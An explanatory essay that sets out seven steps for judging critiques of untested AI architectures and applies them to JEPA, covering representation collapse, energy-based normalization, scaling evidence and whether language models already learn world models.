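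## Judging critiques of an untested architecture, worked through on JEPA

People often have to judge a new architecture before anyone has built a large version of it. They can't yet know whether it will succeed, but they can examine the arguments against it in seven steps.

1. Restate the critique with its family, task and budget. "It won't scale" could be about one program or all its relatives, and about this year's budget or any budget. Until the critic settles this, no result can count for or against the claim.
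2. Find the premise that is meant to exclude modified versions. Supporters will change the design when it fails, so a critique of the whole approach needs a reason why no change would help. If it has none, it is a critique of present versions.
3. Ask whether the argument would also condemn something that already works. If it would, at least one of its premises is false.
4. Look for the cheapest repair and its cost, because engineers will try that first. If the repair adds 2% to the training bill, the objection is minor. If it removes the reason for using the architecture, the objection is serious.
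5. Ask for the size of the effect as well as its direction. Errors build up in almost any process with many steps, but it matters whether they ruin the result after ten steps or ten million.
6. Ask for a discriminating prediction, an observable result that the critique expects and the architecture's defenders do not. Ask the critic, too, what result would change their mind. An experiment can't settle a dispute if both sides expect the same outcome.
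7. Put the same questions to the proposal. Refuting a bad critique doesn't make an architecture good, and supporters leave out budgets and deadlines as often as critics do.

The third step is quick but easy to misuse. An argument that nothing heavier than air can fly also rules out birds, so it must contain a mistake, even if nobody can say where. Finding a mistake this way doesn't prove that aeroplanes are possible, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. The counterexample also has to satisfy every premise of the argument. Birds don't refute the argument that steam engines are too heavy for the power they produce, because that argument is only about steam-powered flight. Guerzhoy's ImageNet example worked against the Ingenia theorem because nothing in the proof depended on the data being about people.

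### How JEPA works

The Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, is a good test of these steps because it has prominent supporters and published critics, but no one has yet built a very large system with it. LeCun proposed it in 2022 and offers it as an alternative to language models.

A JEPA has two main parts. The encoder turns an input, such as a picture, into a list of numbers called an embedding, a learned summary of the input. The predictor uses the embedding of the visible part of the input to predict the embedding of the missing part. *The Annotated JEPA* (Litman, 2026) explains the image version, I-JEPA, which hides regions of a picture and predicts their embeddings from the visible regions, without having to generate the hidden regions themselves.

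JEPA predicts summaries because much of the world is unpredictable and unimportant. *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?* (animajumdar, 2026) gives the example of leaves moving in the background of a video. A model that predicts every pixel must use some of its capacity on the leaves, but an encoder can omit them. Text has less of this problem. According to Litman, LeCun regards language as already highly compressed, which is why JEPA research has concentrated on images and video.

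A JEPA that controls a robot also needs to know what the robot does. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, write the basic design as

$$z_t = \text{enc}(o_t), \qquad \hat{z}_{t+1} = \text{pred}(z_t, a_t), \qquad L_{\text{pred}} = \|\hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2.$$

Here $o_t$ is the camera frame at time $t$, $z_t$ is its summary and $a_t$ is the robot's action. The predictor produces $\hat{z}_{t+1}$, a guess at the summary of the next frame. The loss $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the squared distance between the guess and the actual summary. LeWorldModel uses 192 numbers per summary, while a 224 by 224 pixel colour image contains about 150,000.

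To plan, the system encodes the current frame and a picture of the goal. It then tries many random action sequences inside the model and checks which ones end with a summary close to the goal's. It generates new sequences similar to the best ones and repeats the search. The robot carries out only the first few actions of the best plan, then looks at the scene again and replans.

### Results and scale

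*Human-JEPA* (2026) lists versions of JEPA for images, video, audio, human skeletons, 3D scenes and LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. The best-known large version is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025. It has about a billion weights and was trained on more than a million hours of video. Meta then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a version, V-JEPA 2-AC, that predicts the effects of a robot arm's actions. Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) report in *V-JEPA 2.1* that its successor raised the success rate in grasping objects with a real robot by 20 percentage points.

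LeWorldModel is far smaller, with 15 million weights, and trains in a few hours on a single graphics chip. In simulation, its success rate at pushing a block into position was 18% higher than that of PLDM, an earlier JEPA. It was slightly worse at moving a cube with a robot arm than DINO-WM, which uses a large ready-made encoder. It also did worse than both on the simplest task, finding the way between two rooms.

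The newest control results are much better than earlier ones. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) compares a new model with previous JEPAs on planning from images. The success rate rose from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks that involve a lot of physical contact, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on tasks that need long plans.

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised its $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. By early June it had about a dozen people and no product, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In September its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, still described it as in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

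### Collapse to a constant summary

The oldest technical objection to JEPA is that the easiest way to predict a summary is to make every summary the same. Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025) prove in *Critiques of World Models* that this solution is always available. If the encoder gives the same list $c$ for every frame and the predictor always outputs $c$, the loss is $\|c - c\|^2 = 0$, the lowest possible value, even though the system has learned nothing.

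Training can also drift towards this cheat without reaching it fully. If the encoder multiplies every summary by 0.1 and the predictor adjusts to match, the loss falls by 99%, but the predictions are no more useful. *LeWorldModel* describes existing JEPA methods as highly prone to collapse.

The proof assumes that training minimises the prediction error and nothing else. It therefore covers only a very narrow family of systems and does not rule out versions with an additional safeguard. A claim that every system of this kind must collapse would imply that DINO must collapse too. DINO is a vision model that learns by matching summaries without reconstructing pictures. animajumdar calls it arguably the biggest success of JEPA-style training, because its summaries have given excellent results in judging distances and in finding and outlining objects.

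*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, briefly explains the two main kinds of safeguard. One uses a slowly changing copy of the encoder to supply the target summaries. The other adds a term to the loss that rewards informative summaries. *Understanding Early Collapse in Predictive World-Model Pretraining* reports that with a slow copy, the prediction loss can fall quickly at first while the summaries remain useless, because the copy is so similar to the encoder that prediction is trivial. A falling loss is therefore poor evidence that a JEPA is learning, and researchers need to test the summaries in some other way.

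LeWorldModel uses an extra term called SIGReg, which pushes the summaries towards a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, in every direction:

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \, \text{SIGReg}(Z).$$

$Z$ is a batch of summaries, and $\lambda$ sets how much the extra term counts. SIGReg projects the summaries onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the values along each one depart from a bell curve. If all the summaries were the same, the values along each direction would form a single spike, and the penalty would be large. A theorem by Cramér and Wold justifies the method, because a distribution with the right shape along every direction must have the right shape overall.

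Xing and colleagues objected in 2025 that such safeguards are hard to tune and make training brittle. That was a fair description of PLDM, whose loss has seven terms and six adjustable settings. With ten candidate values for each setting, a full search would cover a million combinations. LeWorldModel has only one setting that matters, so ten trials would cover the same range. *LeVJEPA* (2026) extends a collapse-free objective to video training and reports using less compute and achieving better accuracy than earlier methods. The safeguards are now easy to apply, at least at the scales researchers have tried.

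Xing and colleagues prefer a different fix, a decoder that turns the predicted summary back into the next frame. A constant summary would always produce the same picture, so it couldn't match two different frames. This prevents total collapse, but the model must again predict leaves. The summary may also still leave out what matters. A ball that covers 0.1% of the picture contributes little to the total error, so the summary could omit it even with a decoder.

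That problem leads to a narrower critique that is harder to answer. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) argues that the usual safeguards check only overall statistics, such as how varied the summaries are, and that a model can pass these checks while losing information about causes and effects. For example, a summary could vary a great deal with the lighting but omit whether the robot's gripper is closed. LeWorldModel shows mild signs of this. Probes (small models trained to read a quantity off the summaries) recovered a block's location with a correlation of 0.99 but its angle with only 0.90. Pictures decoded from its predictions kept the layout of a scene but lost details such as the angle of the arm's tip.

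A good test would be to train much larger JEPAs on varied video and probe their representations for small details that determine whether an action succeeds. If the critique is right, these details will be missing even when the overall statistics look healthy. Defenders should expect the details to survive if they help predict what happens next.

### The sum over every possible sequence

LeCun presents JEPA as an energy-based model, as PPC Land describes. Such a model gives each combination of inputs and outputs a number called its energy, which should be low if they fit together and high if they don't. A common objection is that turning energies into probabilities is impossibly expensive. Miranda (2026), in *Why Energy-Based Models?*, sets out the calculation for text. If a model gives a whole sequence $x$ the energy $E(x)$, its probability is

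$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x'} e^{-E(x')}.$$

The normalizing sum $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one, so it has to include every possible sequence $x'$. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a length of $T$, that is $V^T$ terms. A language model that generates one token at a time also needs normalizing sums, but each covers only the $V$ options for the next token, so the total is $V \times T$ terms. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a text of 100 tokens, the language model sums 5 million terms and the energy-based model about $10^{470}$.

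This is a claim about feasible cost, and the arithmetic is right. The conclusion that energy-based models can't work needs another premise, that they have to compute $Z$. Physicists have shown for decades that this is false. A block of 1,000 tiny magnets, each pointing up or down, has about $10^{301}$ arrangements, and the formula for their probabilities contains the same kind of sum. Since 1953 physicists have simulated such systems without computing it, because a simulation only needs to compare one arrangement with another:

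$$\frac{p(x_1)}{p(x_2)} = e^{E(x_2) - E(x_1)}.$$

$Z$ appears in both probabilities, so it cancels in their ratio. If one answer has an energy of 2 and another an energy of 5, the first is $e^3$, or about 20, times as probable. A system that only has to pick the better of two candidates can do so without computing $Z$.

Training is harder because the standard method, which makes the training examples as probable as possible, does require $Z$. Miranda points to score matching, which uses only the rate at which $\log p(x)$ changes as $x$ changes. $Z$ drops out because it is the same for every $x$. Tokens don't vary smoothly, however, so text requires a modified version of the method. Finding a low-energy text among $10^{470}$ candidates is also a problem. Miranda doesn't treat these problems as a reason to give up, and his group plans to convert a trained language model into an energy-based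 one.

JEPA doesn't need the sum at all. Its loss is a squared distance, and *VJEPA* (2026) points out that this amounts to assuming a simple probability distribution around the prediction. If that distribution is a bell curve with a fixed spread $\sigma$, then

$$-\log p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t) = \frac{\|\hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}.$$

The constant serves as $Z$. It has a short known formula and doesn't depend on the network's weights, so training can ignore it. LeWorldModel doesn't sum over all possible futures in either training or planning.

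In an ordinary probability model, the normalizing sum $Z$ forces a trade-off, because making one outcome more probable makes the others less so. JEPA avoids the sum, and its prediction error imposes no such trade-off. A collapsed JEPA gives every possible next frame an energy of zero, and the prediction error doesn't penalise this. The safeguards against collapse do the sum's job with little computation, whereas the sum itself would take an enormous amount. A critic who has accepted those safeguards therefore can't raise the missing sum as a separate objection.

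The other drawback is that a squared distance suits a future with one likely outcome. Suppose a car is equally likely to turn left or right, and the summary records this as −1 or +1. Predicting either turn gives an average squared error of 2, while predicting 0 gives an error of 1. Training therefore favours a prediction that the car will do neither. *VJEPA* replaces the single prediction with a probability distribution, but *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, notes that researchers have so far tested this only in theory and toy experiments. Driving videos with real junctions would be a better test of whether the problem matters.

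### Scale and breadth

Critics also point out, correctly, that JEPA has not been shown to work at anything like the scale or breadth of language models. GPT-3, released in 2020, had about 175 times as many weights as V-JEPA 2 and more than 11,000 times as many as LeWorldModel. JEPA models cover many kinds of sensory data, but each handles a narrow set of tasks, and none writes software or proves theorems.

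The criticism needs no further argument as a description of present systems, but it can't support a forecast that JEPA won't scale without a premise about larger versions. The same reasoning would have led people to reject the transformer in 2017, when the largest one in the original paper had 213 million weights. But it would also have led them to correctly reject most of the transformer modifications that Narang and colleagues tested, so the transformer's success doesn't show that JEPA will also succeed.

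The lack of a large JEPA system is still some evidence against the approach. Suppose there is a 95% chance that nobody would have built a broad, powerful one by now if JEPA can't match language models, and a 60% chance if it can, because few groups have tried and the funding arrived only recently. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.6, which would raise a 50% probability of failure to 61%. If Meta tried hard between 2022 and 2025, the 60% figure should be lower, which would make the evidence against JEPA stronger.

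Video models are closer rivals to JEPA than language models are. Unlike JEPA, they predict pixels, and animajumdar writes that they dominated world modelling for robots in early 2026. They have a clear training task and standard measures of quality, and film and social media companies will pay to improve them whether or not robots benefit. But objects in their videos still duplicate, vanish or change shape, and the videos used in robotics lose quality after 20 or 30 seconds. animajumdar expects video models to lead for two or three years, but would bet on JEPAs being a critical part of robot world models in about five years.

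Some evidence suggests that predicting summaries helps where its supporters say it should. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, found that this was more robust than predicting inputs when observations were unpredictable or planning was difficult. According to their theory, a longer summary can represent the world more accurately but takes more data to learn. Their experiments were designed to validate the theory, so they are weak evidence of how large the advantage would be in a commercial robot.

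Researchers could test this by training JEPAs and video models with equal computation and data at several sizes, covering at least a 100-fold range, and comparing them on the same robots. If JEPA's advantage on long plans grew with size, that would be strong evidence for JEPA. If video models caught up, JEPA might still require less computation for small systems. LeWAM's gains don't settle the question because its main comparison is with earlier JEPAs.

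### Do language models already have world models?

Some critics think JEPA is unnecessary because language models will learn whatever model of the world they need. In a debate with LeCun reported by The Decoder, the Google DeepMind physicist Adam Brown argued that predicting the next token can produce complicated abilities the way evolution did, by applying a simple rule on a huge scale. He pointed out that language models solve olympiad problems that weren't in their training data. Researchers have also found pathways inside the models that do mathematics, although nobody programmed them. Brown saw no sign that progress was levelling off.

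LeCun replied that token prediction works for language because a dictionary is finite. A video has endless possible continuations, and no model can list a probability for each. He added that robots still can't clear a dinner table or fill a dishwasher.

Part of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says the term has come to stand for everything present AI systems lack (蒋, 2026, *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, in Chinese). LeCun more usefully defines a world model as something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions" (quoted in O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*). By that definition, a language model that can predict how a change will affect a program has a world model of software, regardless of what it knows about dishes.

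A model may also predict well without a coherent picture of its subject. A 2024 study trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis. The model gave sensible routes between two places but did badly when it had to take a detour, which a driver with a good mental map could handle. Good performance on ordinary cases is therefore weak evidence of a complete world model. The study doesn't show that a much larger model with more varied training would fail too.

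A good internal model is of limited use if the system can't extract the information it holds. *Imagine, Don't Narrate* tested this with simulated conversations in which hidden quantities such as trust changed over time. Three generative models with 117 to 350 million weights learned these dynamics internally, but when they predicted the future by writing it out, they lost 89 to 100% of the signal within five steps. A JEPA-style model avoided this loss by predicting the hidden state directly. The models were tiny by current standards, so the percentages may not apply to leading systems, but the experiment shows that having a world model and using it for planning are different abilities.

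The critique therefore compares JEPA with its competitors and doesn't address whether JEPA can work. The same objection could have been made to transformers in 2017, when LSTMs already translated text for millions of people, but transformers replaced them anyway. To show that JEPA is unnecessary, Brown's side would need language models to match it on cost, speed and use of data as well as ability. JEPA's supporters can't yet claim that it is faster, either. LeWorldModel plans up to 48 times as fast as DINO-WM, but DINO-WM also predicts summaries, so the figure doesn't compare JEPA with language models.

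LeCun's dinner table example could test his position against Brown's. A robot that runs on a language model and one that runs on a JEPA would get the same hours of robot data, then clear tables in homes they haven't seen. If Brown is right, the language-model robot will manage the task as language models improve, whereas if LeCun is right, it will stay far behind the JEPA robot however large the language model becomes.

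### The same questions for JEPA

If the premises of LeCun's argument from compounding errors were true, the argument would also rule out JEPA, because a JEPA predicts each summary from the one it has just predicted, as Xing and colleagues point out. *LeWorldModel* confirms that errors accumulate as plans get longer and lists short planning horizons as a limitation of the model. Systems that plan this way typically look only 10 to 20 steps ahead, according to Xing and colleagues. Frequent replanning limits the accumulation of errors, much as feedback from tools does for agents built on language models.

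LeCun also argues from the amount of data, estimating in his slides that a four-year-old has received $1.1 \times 10^{14}$ bytes through the eyes, slightly more than the $0.9 \times 10^{14}$ bytes of text that a language model trains on. The comparison is a good reason to think video contains a lot to learn from, but a byte count doesn't measure how much, because a security camera recording an empty corridor for long enough would produce just as many bytes.

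The theory behind JEPA has strict conditions, like the theorems against other architectures. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove that a JEPA with Gaussian summaries can recover the real variables behind what it sees, such as the positions of objects, up to a simple linear transformation. The proof covers worlds that change by fixed rules with random noise added. Among those worlds, the guarantee holds only if the variables follow a bell curve. It weakens gradually when the conditions are only nearly met, but a light switch is either on or off, which is far from a bell curve. JEPAs may still learn about light switches, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

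The claim that JEPA leads to human-level intelligence covers a family of architectures but has no agreed test, budget or date. animajumdar's bet is easier to check because it is limited to a specific field and a period of about five years. It would be easier still if "critical" were defined by a measure, such as how far a robot's success rate falls when engineers remove the JEPA. A small chance of success can justify a trial, as the pilot example showed, so investors in AMI Labs don't have to believe LeCun is right.

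| Critique | Kind of claim | Best answer so far | What would decide it | Strength in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training collapses to constant summaries | A theorem about training on prediction error alone | An extra loss term or a slow copy of the encoder | Settled for small models; larger ones need the same check | Proved for the bare design, wrong about the approach |
| Summaries lose details that matter for action | A claim about learnability | Most physical quantities survive in simple tests | Probes for small, decisive details in large models | Moderate |
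| The normalizing sum has $V^T$ terms | A calculation of cost | JEPA never computes the sum | Nothing more for JEPA; for whole texts, a comparison at equal cost | None against JEPA; strong against computing exact probabilities of whole texts |
| JEPA is unproven at scale and breadth | A report on present versions | Control results are improving quickly | Comparisons with video models over a 100-fold range of computation | True as a report, weak as a forecast |
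| Language models already learn world models | A claim that a rival makes JEPA unnecessary | A rival may still be slower, costlier or worse at planning | Robot tests with equal data in unfamiliar homes | Strong for text and software, undecided for physical tasks |
| JEPA's own predictions drift | A calculation that depends on the error rate | Frequent replanning | Success rates as plans get longer | Moderate for long plans, weak for short ones |
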